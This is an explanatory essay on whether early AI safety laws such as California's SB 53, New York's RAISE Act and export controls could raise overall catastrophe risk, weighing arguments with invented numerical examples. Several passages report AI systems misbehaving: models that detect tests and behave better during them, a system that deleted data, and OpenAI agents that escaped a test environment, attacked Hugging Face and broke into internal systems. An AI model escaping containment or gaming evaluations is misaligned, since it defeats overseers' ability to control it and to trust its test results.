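# Whether early AI safety regulation can raise overall risk through its long-run effects

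## What it means for a safety rule to raise risk

Near-term AI safety regulation consists of binding rules that governments adopt now or in the next few years to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these rules concern the few companies that train "frontier models". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. For example, a model might help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, or evade human control.

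A safety rule affects more than the conduct of the companies it regulates. A company may move its work abroad. A rival country may hurry to catch up, or may copy the rule, and a later legislature may build on it or override it. These responses can take years, and some could leave the world in more danger than if the government had done nothing. It is hard to deny that this can happen, but deciding whether to expect it from a given rule is much more difficult. The argument over early regulation goes wrong when people treat the possibility of greater danger as enough reason to expect it.

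### The rules and their status in December 2026

The mildest rules require disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves the choice of safety practices largely to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch".

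Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the state when something has gone seriously wrong. California allows 15 days, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) allows 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York has already opened the portal where large developers must register, but the Act's reporting duties do not bind anyone until it takes effect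 on January 1, 2027.

Testing and audit rules add a check on what developers claim. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

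Another safety rule is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic risk", reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these duties applied from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026.

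A compute threshold determines whom a rule covers by the amount of computation used to train a model. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and both count the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning (Davis Polk, 2026). Legislators like the measure because computation is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what they care about, the model's capabilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* warns that rules based on computing power will miss dangerous models if better algorithms let developers build them with less computation.

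Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission first. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments might license the deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development too. None of the three state laws requires a license, and licensing remains a proposal.

Export controls restrict the supply of chips, and the United States has changed course on them more than once. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. At the start of December, members of Congress were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defense bill.

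Limits on development are the strongest type of safety rule, and they are mostly still proposals. One standard that Anderljung and colleagues list would have developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, made a related proposal about release, calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

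These rules differ so much that the question of whether AI regulation raises risk probably has no single answer. Requiring a company to publish a document gives it little reason to leave the country, but preventing a country from buying chips gives it a strong reason to make its own.

### Overall risk, direct effects and long-run effects

Overall risk is the total probability of catastrophe from all routes, including those the rule's drafters never considered. Definitions of catastrophe vary. California's law sets a low threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarizes as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. Many people who worry about advanced AI have human extinction in mind. A rule could make the smaller event less likely and do nothing about the larger one, so any figure for risk needs a stated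 event and period.

A rule's direct effect is the change in the danger it targets, among those it binds. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a company skipped a test, and the company then runs the test and fixes a fault, that is a direct effect. A long-run effect comes later, through the responses of other actors. Other states might adopt the Illinois audit, or a developer might shift its work to a place without one.

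Put the two together and the result is the net effect. If R₀ is overall risk without the rule and R₁ is overall risk with it, then

net effect = R₁ − R₀ = direct effect + long-run effect.

A minus sign means that the rule made the world safer. A plus sign means that it backfired.

A safety rule's short-term and long-term effects on risk can easily have opposite signs. Chip controls are the standard example. The Institute for Law & AI considers them valuable in the short term but potentially counterproductive in the long term, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips will invest in alternatives. It suggests that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended consequence of restricted access to chips. It also reports that other analysts think fears of a home-grown Chinese chip industry are overblown. The mechanism is easy to describe, but its size is disputed,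 and whether the controls raise or lower overall risk depends on that size.

### What would otherwise happen

R₀, the baseline, is the hardest part of the calculation because nobody ever observes it. The level of risk before the rule is a poor substitute, since risk can change for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, reports that in the year after the law passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. This is no reason to think that SB 53 caused the rise in danger, because models were becoming more capable everywhere and would have done so without it. Likewise, if the danger had fallen that year for some unrelated reason, the law would have deserved no credit.

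A proper baseline includes the safety work that companies do anyway. Developers commonly publish a "system card" or "model card" that describes a new model and the tests they ran on it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that a developer who puts the required information in such a card complies with the RAISE Act's rule on transparency reports. If a company's cards already contain that information, the rule changes almost nothing when it takes effect.

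New York's law turns a large developer's published framework from a promise it could have dropped quietly into a legal duty. If the developer fails to follow the framework, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. How much this improves safety depends on what the company would have done under pressure from a competitor if there were no law. The direct effect is close to zero if the company would have kept its promise anyway, but could be large if it would have broken it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough, which is in effect a forecast about how companies would behave without a law. Someone who trusts the companies more will expect the same law to improve safety less.

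The baseline should also include later laws. As of December 2, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. The bill would cover developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would stop states from imposing their own new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

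Suppose Congress would have passed a similar law in 2028 whatever the states did. A state law that takes effect in 2027 is then responsible only for one year of difference and for any change it caused in the content of the federal law. The second effect could easily be larger. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will give Congress evidence to use. It is just as easy to imagine companies, tired of several state regimes, lobbying for a weak national law that overrides them all.

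A safety rule backfires if it leads to more risk than having no rule at all. SB 53 asks for less than SB 1047 would have, and a person might reasonably think that the stronger bill was better. If that is right, SB 53 is a second-best law, but this does not show that it backfired.

### A worked example

In an invented case, the chance of catastrophe over some fixed period is 20 percent without any rule. A proposed rule would directly cut that by 0.5 percentage points. Its long-run effects on the risk are best described by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, so there is about a two-thirds chance that they lower or raise the risk by no more than 3 points.

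The rule raises overall risk if its long-run effects add more than 0.5 points. That threshold is one-sixth of a standard deviation above the mean, and about 43 percent of a bell curve lies above it. An opponent can therefore truthfully say that the rule has a 43 percent chance of making the world more dangerous.

The rule is still a good one on these numbers. It has a 43 percent chance of raising risk, by 2.2 percentage points on average, and a 57 percent chance of lowering it, by 2.6 points on average. The expected net effect is a fall of 0.5 points, the same as the direct effect, because the long-run effects have a mean of zero. Averaged over everything the rule might do, the probability of a catastrophe under it is 19.5 percent.

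If there is instead some reason to think that the long-run effects lean toward harm, with a mean rise in risk of 0.6 points, the expected net effect becomes a rise of 0.1 points, and the rule is harmful in expectation.

| Mean of long-run effects (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that the rule raises risk | Expected net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31% | −0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 43% | −0.5 |
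| 0 | 6 | 47% | −0.5 |
| +0.6 | 3 | 51% | +0.1 |

The first three rows differ only in how unpredictable the long-run effects are. Greater unpredictability moves the chance of backfire closer to one half, but never above it, and does not change the expected effect. In the last row, the chance of backfire is only 8 points higher than in the second, but the rule is now harmful in expectation. Unpredictability alone does not make a rule harmful in expectation, but a systematic tendency for the long-run effects to raise risk does if it is larger than the direct benefit.

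An argument that early regulation is harmful therefore has to explain why its long-run effects should lean towards harm, and roughly how far. Uncertainty about those effects is not a reason to expect harm. The Institute for Law & AI suggests two reasons. Where new companies can enter a market easily, a rule that binds only the established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous ones. A rule that nobody can enforce may create an illusion of oversight while the harmful practice continues. Regulation could also have long-run benefits. SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks, and if it does, later laws should be better than they would have been.

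The example is simpler than any real case. Risk cannot fall below zero, so if the baseline were 1 percent instead of 20, long-run effects could not lower it by 3 points, and a symmetrical bell curve would not describe them accurately. The mean of zero is also an assumption, and some philosophers deny that anyone is justified in making it.

### Three views of early regulation

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma, in which a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a delayed one may leave society exposed. People disagree about the long-run effects of acting early. Some think early rules are likely to raise overall risk, because relocation, racing between rivals, and bad laws that outlast the reasons for them will on average reduce safety more than the rules improve it. Others think waiting is more dangerous, because AI is advancing faster than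 legislatures can act and a government that starts late will lack the information and institutions it needs. A third group thinks the direction of the long-run effect cannot be known, because there are strong reasons on both sides and no justified way to weigh them.

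## The view that early AI regulation is likely to raise risk

Some defenders of this view take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously and oppose regulation partly for that reason, because they expect it to weaken safety work or leave AI under the control of worse actors. In the terms of the worked example, they expect the net harm from a rule's long-run effects to exceed its direct benefit.

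*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case through four short stories. In them, safety staff spend their time on outdated requirements, regulators favor the applicants they find easy to understand, a country loses influence through its own ban, and a licensing law strengthens the companies that advance AI fastest. The writer calls the stories archetypes more than predictions and made some of them incompatible on purpose. Still, the writer strongly expects more than one of these dynamics if heavy regulation passes.

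The heavy regulation in these stories includes an agency that must approve every model, official rationing of computing power, a national ban and a license for large models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted nothing like these measures.

### Reasons to expect harm on average

In the first story, a safety engineer called Alice has a new model that is slightly worse than the old one at recognizing certain faces, mostly those of people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. A federal agency will not approve the model until she fixes this. Alice thinks the fault is trivial and wants to investigate some worrying capabilities that the standard checks may have missed. Her manager agrees that the fault hardly matters, but tells her she will lose her job if she works on anything but the approval.

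On this view, early AI safety regulation tends to raise risk because legislators who write safety requirements before anyone understands the danger will probably get many of them wrong. Safety teams then spend time on useless requirements that they could have spent on useful ones.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei reports that something similar has happened at Anthropic, the AI developer he runs. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy set fixed requirements for future models. He says that under requirements like these, the unimportant ones can easily end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be covered. He adds that a company can revise its own policy, but changing a law is much harder. His account is useful evidence because he favors binding regulation and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But it is one executive's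 impression, and 95 percent of compliance effort could be a small part of a company's total safety effort.

The argument also assumes that the safety team stays the same size. If a law moves six of a company's ten safety engineers from studying the worst dangers to doing paperwork, the company loses more than half of its useful safety work, but if it hires six more people to do the paperwork, it loses only money. A company with no safety team might become safer even under a mediocre list. California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting developers choose their own safety practices, so Alice's story is a much better objection to a detailed approval system than to a disclosure law.

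A related worry is that regulators will favor large organizations. In the post's second story, a small group asks an agency for computing power to run a harmless interpretability experiment, which studies what goes on inside a model. The agency refuses, while approving huge requests from leading AI companies and military contractors. It does so because its procedures were written with large organizations in mind and its officials know those organizations well, not because they oppose safety research. The post compares this to the main US environmental review law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. If the pattern holds for AI, rationing computing power would most restrict the people doing the safest work.

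The story about licensing takes the same idea further. In it, Congress requires a license to train any model above a compute threshold. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, disappear, along with the safety research that outsiders did on them. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few large companies. Their profits double, and three of them soon make more than half of the country's manufactured goods.

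David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made the political version of this argument in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily obey. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with low revenue. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. If he is right, the licensing law causes only part of the concentration in the story, since some would have happened without it.

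Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, is less confident about the exemptions. He notes that startups dispute whether revenue limits spare them the cost of compliance, and he warns that rules favoring established companies can worsen the concentration of power. That is a plausible systematic effect, but its effect on overall risk is harder to determine. Fewer companies at the frontier could mean less competition to release models early, but it could also give a handful of executives enormous power. Whether concentration makes the world less safe depends on which of these effects is larger.

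Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that such mistakes might last because companies build their business around a statute once it is in force, and the people who earn a living from compliance become a constituency for keeping it. They think compute thresholds already show the problem, because legislators meant them to cover only the largest models, but ordinary models will soon exceed them. They also think a bad rule can spread. California's flammability standard for furniture in effect became the national standard, and manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health became clear only later.

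The furniture standard is a good example of a safety rule that created a new danger, but most of the harm they describe is lost innovation and wasted money. These losses matter, but they do not raise the probability of catastrophe unless the lost innovation would have made AI safer. They come closest to arguing that regulation raises this probability when they discuss audits and disclosures that the government lacks the expertise to assess. They think such rules draw attention away from the problems that matter most.

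Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the common law, under which courts decide who must pay after something goes wrong. That approach lets courts refine the law as they learn from real cases. It is less suited to the catastrophes at issue here, since a damages award cannot undo them.

### The argument from government incentives

A broader argument is that governments can't be expected to regulate AI well, whatever rules they adopt. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another LessWrong post from 2023, blames incompetence and special interests. It accepts that governments must regulate pollution, public health and finance because no regulation would be worse, but predicts that AI companies would easily evade the rules. It expects them to avoid recertification by presenting a dangerous new model as a small update of an old one, as it says Boeing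 did with the 737 MAX 8.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, argued in 2024 that governments have little incentive to care about harms that are global and far in the future, and a strong incentive to advance AI for their own purposes.

The main reply came from readers of the 2023 post. One asked whether the post had named any way regulation would be worse than none. Another thought AI rules would resemble other rules, with a lot of waste, a few harmful provisions and a few good ones. This reader added that a single good provision could be worth a great deal if AI threatens everyone. A third agreed that the 737 MAX shows regulatory capture but pointed out that air travel is heavily regulated and extremely safe.

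This reply works well against the claim that governments are incompetent. A government that is merely bad at writing rules will produce useless and unpredictable ones, but neither quality makes a rule harmful in expectation.

The argument from incentives is stronger because incentives push policy in a particular direction. A government that wants powerful AI for its army and economy may use any authority over AI to speed up its development. But the government has that motive whether or not it passes a safety law, and it can already fund or buy AI, so the law is responsible only for any further speed-up it causes.

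A defender of Tabarrok's position could say that this misses how politics works. People who call for regulation can't choose an ideal rule. They give power to a legislature and an agency, and lobbyists and frightened voters then influence how those bodies use it. On this view, regulation should be judged by the average rule this process produces, which could be bad even if some rules are good. Dickinson and Frazier give a reason to take this argument seriously. They doubt that the United States will adopt laws that expire or adjust as evidence comes in, because elections reward visible action more than patience.

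The answer is fair when the proposal is to create a powerful agency with broad discretion. It is much weaker against an existing statute such as SB 53, because anyone can read what the law requires. The average quality of government regulation is then only a starting assumption, which the details of the law can overturn.

### Stories that show only a possibility

The remaining story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* begins with a hit film in which AI kills everyone on Earth. The film frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies and banning large clusters of advanced chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, China continues its AI work, and American influence declines. Within one to four years AI is as capable as before, but the research now takes place in the countries least concerned about safety. The safety work done on weak systems in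 the meantime proves useless.

Each step is possible, and the post claims only that something like this could happen if fear drives policy. For the ban to raise risk, three conditions must all hold. Other countries must catch up quickly, they must care less about safety, and the years gained must produce nothing of value. If other countries joined the ban, or if the safety research proved useful, the same ban could lower risk. Without evidence on how likely each step is, the story gives a reason to examine relocation and rivalry carefully, but no estimate of their net effect on risk.

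Bronwyn Howell's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argues about what happens after a restriction ends. Her example is early motoring. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards in front of any self-propelled vehicle and warn riders and drivers of horses, so vehicles could go no faster than a walk. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1896.

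Howell thinks the law failed in three ways. It denied people the benefit of faster travel. It treated the motor vehicle like a horse that might bolt, although an engine has no will of its own and was far less likely to escape its driver's control. It also stopped the public from learning how to behave around faster vehicles. People were used to slow ones with a man walking in front, so when the law ended they did not get out of the way quickly enough, and many more were harmed. In an earlier AEI article, *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), she calls this a false sense of security.

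Only the last of these failures could make a safety rule increase harm. Slower travel is a drawback, and a rule that guards against the wrong danger does little good. The claim about learning gives a mechanism by which protection now could lead to injuries later, but Howell offers no casualty figures to support it. Injuries would have risen after 1896 in any case, as more cars went faster. Without the red flag, people would still have had to learn, and some would have been hit while learning. To show that the law raised the total number of injuries, she would need to compare those it prevented before 1896 with the extra ones it caused afterward.

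Howell believes that current AI rules repeat the mistake because legislators are treating systems such as ChatGPT like older, more predictable software. The comparison fits some rules better than others, since keeping the public away from AI could delay learning, but making developers report dangerous incidents should speed it up. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 so that evidence from them could help legislators write better-targeted rules later.

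### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) makes the most general argument in this debate, which concerns safety measures of every kind. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Falling from higher up would kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so you should refuse.

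Applied to AI, the argument has these premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The authors suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
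4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not do it.

Proponents of this view conclude that we should not provide the safety measures. They do not apply this conclusion to everything called safety. Sterilizing surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous, and locking a door does not make burglars stronger. They think AI is different because safety measures allow it to keep becoming more powerful.

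The natural objection is that failure is not certain. The authors call this response optimism, and a small calculation shows how much optimism it takes. Suppose that without safety measures AI will certainly fail early and do an amount of harm *h*. With them, it fails later with probability *q*, does a larger amount of harm *H*, and otherwise never fails. The safety measures are worth having if

*qH* < *h*, or equivalently *q* < *h*/*H*.

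If a late failure would be ten times as harmful as an early one, safety measures must have a better than 90 percent chance of preventing failure altogether, not just make it somewhat less likely. If a late failure would be a thousand times as harmful, the chance must be better than 99.9 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such reliability, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, including regulators and off switches. They call this bottlenecking. They also describe a "perfection barrier", meaning that safety requires increasingly precise control, while a powerful system can do damage without any precision. They argue that using AI to improve safety does not solve the problem, because even if its powers to protect and to harm are equal on average, they will fluctuate, and one bad period could be disastrous.

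These are good reasons to think that perfect safety is hard, but they do not prove the first premise. Two of the three authors later co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne). *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive AI, and in two of these, alignment and oversight, extremely powerful systems exist but do not destroy humanity. In their reply to critics, they deny having claimed that the chance of successful alignment is extremely low. This does not contradict the earlier paper, because humanity could survive an accident that kills 10,000 people. But it shows that the certainty is an assumption, and that the authors do not extend it to the worst outcomes.

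A second response, which the authors call mitigation, disputes the premise that failures get worse as AI gets stronger. With a net under the climber, a higher fall need not hurt more. The authors reply that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. They add that making the timing of failures more variable can raise expected harm even if the average stays the same, because late failures are so much worse. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since they can both prevent a fall and slow one. Many proposed AI rules look more like handles than chalk. For example, better security around a model makes theft less likely, and prompt incident reporting helps others respond to a failure and avoid the next one.

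The third response, holism, is that it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. This response challenges the second premise, because the example shows that the world can be better overall even when the first failure is worse. The authors classify it as a challenge to the third premise.

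Holism also includes the idea that people learn from failures. The authors reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. The climbing analogy seems weakest here, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while developers keep their models, chips and know-how after an accident. Unless the accident changes what people do, AI keeps getting more powerful and the world suffers both the early failure and the late one. The argument therefore works only if early failures make later ones less likely or less severe.

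Accidents might sometimes lead to stricter limits on AI. *AI Survival Stories* recommends using them to win support for a ban on more powerful systems, though it explicitly does not propose causing any. In a much milder incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. This hints that companies learn from accidents, but a two-week pause is far from a lasting ban.

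### From safety measures to safety rules

The climber argument says nothing specific about law, so an opponent of regulation has to add some steps. The rule must improve safety enough to delay the first failure, and AI must meanwhile become more powerful than it would have been at an earlier failure. The second condition is easy to overlook. In the simplest case, AI's power at the first failure is

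*P* = *g* × *T*,

where *g* is the speed at which its power grows and *T* is the time until it fails. Suppose a rule extends *T* from four years to six but also cuts *g* by 40 percent. Then *P* falls by 10 percent, and the first failure comes later and at a lower level of power.

A rule that improves testing without limiting development lengthens *T* but doesn't affect *g*, much as chalk helps the climber keep going. A limit on development is more like telling her to stay where she is. A reader discussing Cappelen and colleagues on LessWrong raised this difference as an objection, noting that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause. Cappelen and colleagues say the policy consequences of their argument could include a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, so someone who accepts their premises might favor much stricter regulation than any state has adopted.

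The argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that governments are incompetent. A rule can raise risk in this way only if it works well enough to postpone failure, which a rule that merely wastes people's time does not do. An opponent of a particular law should therefore decide whether to object that it is ineffective or that it is effective enough to postpone failure, since both objections cannot easily be true of the same law.

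The two complaints can be combined. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more investment and become dangerous sooner. A rule that did nothing except reassure investors could have this effect. Regulation might also make investors nervous, as one commenter on the incompetence post hoped. Nobody in this exchange offers evidence about which effect is larger.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

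Some proponents still hold this view. In August 2026 Sacks warned that any regulatory agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that this would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which he said would not accept the same constraints. Kahn objects that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. That weakens the claim that China will not regulate AI, but labeling rules are a small burden compared with the approval system Sacks has in mind.

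Frazier's position has changed mostly in emphasis. In September 2025 he and Dickinson wrote that doing nothing might be the best option, but they allowed for narrow, temporary laws where AI created new systemic risks. By January 2026 Frazier wanted governments to leave most AI alone and intervene only against proven risks at the frontier. He still asked for expiry dates and for data on whether each rule works.

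Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, more clearly judges each law separately. He opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI risk, that he fears locking in a bad arrangement and so bringing about the world people want to avoid. Ball has since announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, so he now has a stake in the rules.

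Amodei never shared the general view, but he accepted part of it. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that legislation written ahead of the evidence was likely to impose pointless requirements and miss the main dangers, and he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks had arrived, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He now wants powerful models to be tested independently, and he wants the government to have the power to block the release of any that present unacceptable risks. He thinks his earlier caution made sense at the time but no longer does.

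People who accept Frazier's standard must therefore say what would count as proof of a risk and whether the events of 2026 already supply it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a way to prepare without answering those questions first. The government would avoid overregulation in the short term while building its ability to regulate competently, so that it can act if the need becomes clear.

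## The view that waiting is the greater danger

People who want AI rules now usually accept that nobody can measure the danger precisely. They think governments should act anyway, because evidence good enough to convince everyone may come too late to help. In their view, early rules may well do some harm, but leaving AI companies unregulated is more dangerous and harder to correct later.

### Regulating without exact figures

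In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, imagines scientists warning a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to the population. They can't put a number on the risk, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be very dangerous. Tokson thinks only the most radical libertarian would want the agency to wait for exact figures.

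Tokson was answering AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They argued that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on rough estimates when they deal with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although he admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

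Tokson also argues that the estimates are more than guesswork. An estimate can be broken into the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then destroys us. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, an AI system that was supposed to quickly sort data learned to delete it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

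These precedents leave a lot of room for disagreement. With invented figures of 50, 20 and 20 percent for the three chances, the risk of extinction is 2 percent. Halving each figure lowers the risk to 0.25 percent, and doubling each raises it to 16 percent. But most governments would want to reduce even the lowest of these risks if they could.

Tokson argues well against the claim that governments should ignore risks they can't quantify, but his argument does much less to show that a particular rule would make anyone safer. He recommends choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, and says this justifies regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. People who expect rules to backfire deny that they would reduce that risk. Tokson also concedes that a rule could be a mistake for other reasons, such as sacrificing benefits of AI that outweigh the harm it prevents.

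### When the chance to repeal a rule helps

Supporters of early action can add that a legislature can repeal a bad law, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. Tokson does not make this argument, but it would make his case much stronger by giving a reason to try a rule even when its effects are in doubt.

Suppose a proposed rule has a 40 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year, and a 60 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. After two years, everyone can see whether the rule lowers or raises the risk. The table shows the change in risk over ten years, in percentage points, under three policies. The numbers are again invented.

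| Policy | If the rule is helpful | If the rule is harmful | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it and never repeal it | −2.0 | +2.0 | +0.40 |
| Adopt it and repeal it after two years if it is harmful | −2.0 | +0.4 | −0.56 |
| Study the question for two years, then adopt it if it is helpful | −1.6 | 0 | −0.64 |

The possibility of repeal makes the rule worth adopting, even though it is more likely to be harmful than helpful. But waiting is better still if two years of study would reveal as much as two years under the rule. Supporters of acting first therefore need a further argument, such as that the rule will probably help from the start, or that the government will learn what it needs to know only by having the rule.

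The second row also assumes that a rule's harm stops when the rule ends. Opponents can answer that much of the harm would continue. A company that has moved abroad may stay there, and a country that has built its own chip industry in response to export controls will not close it when the controls end. A rule could also cause a catastrophe before anyone repealed it. If the rule's harms are as hard to reverse as these, the asymmetry disappears. Opponents also doubt that legislatures repeal bad rules reliably.

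Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want SB 53 to succeed. Although the law is mild, they think the first decisions about how to apply it will determine how California manages AI risks for years. These decisions include how much detail a safety framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports.

The argument from repeal is therefore much stronger for some rules than for others. If California repealed its disclosure requirements, companies could stop publishing the documents at once, and few of the law's burdens would remain. Repealing chip controls would undo much less of their harm.

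### What weak rules could achieve

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until someone can show that it is safe. They may support much weaker rules in the meantime, even if they don't expect those rules alone to prevent a disaster.

The direct benefits that supporters of early regulation hope for are small. A mandatory test might catch a dangerous fault before release. A company that has to publish a safety framework must at least have one, and outsiders can then press the company to improve it. But most leading developers already publish frameworks, so requiring them would add little.

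Weak rules could also help prepare the government to oversee AI. It can't enforce a limit on powerful models without knowing who can build them, so it needs a way to monitor developers or their chips. A public body that sets safety standards could also settle in advance who would enforce a stricter law. Congress would lose time if it had to find the staff and write the standards during an emergency.

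Early regulation might also bring danger to light sooner. Published test results and whistleblower protections make it harder for a company to hide alarming behavior by its models. This particularly supports acting first, since the rule itself would produce evidence that waiting might not. Even *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 partly for the evidence it should produce.

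This evidence has limits. Models can increasingly detect tests and may behave better than usual during them. Incident reports help only if a company notices the incident and the warning comes in time to act. Supporters also hope that weak rules will make politicians more willing to pass strong ones, but a legislature could equally decide that it has done enough.

Supporters of early regulation concede several drawbacks. Campaigning for a weak law takes time they could spend on a stronger one, unless there is no stronger law to campaign for. Slowing AI delays its benefits as well as its dangers. Companies say rules can get in the way of their own, better safety practices, which supporters find hard to believe given the companies' record. It would be more awkward for supporters if a company wrote a vaguer safety framework once the law made it keep its promises, because the rule would then weaken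 the document it was supposed to strengthen.

The direct benefits of weak rules are so small that even a slight harmful side effect could outweigh them. The case for such rules therefore depends heavily on whether governments would learn something important from them.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can use other programs, and the test environment should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models also broke into parts of its own research systems.

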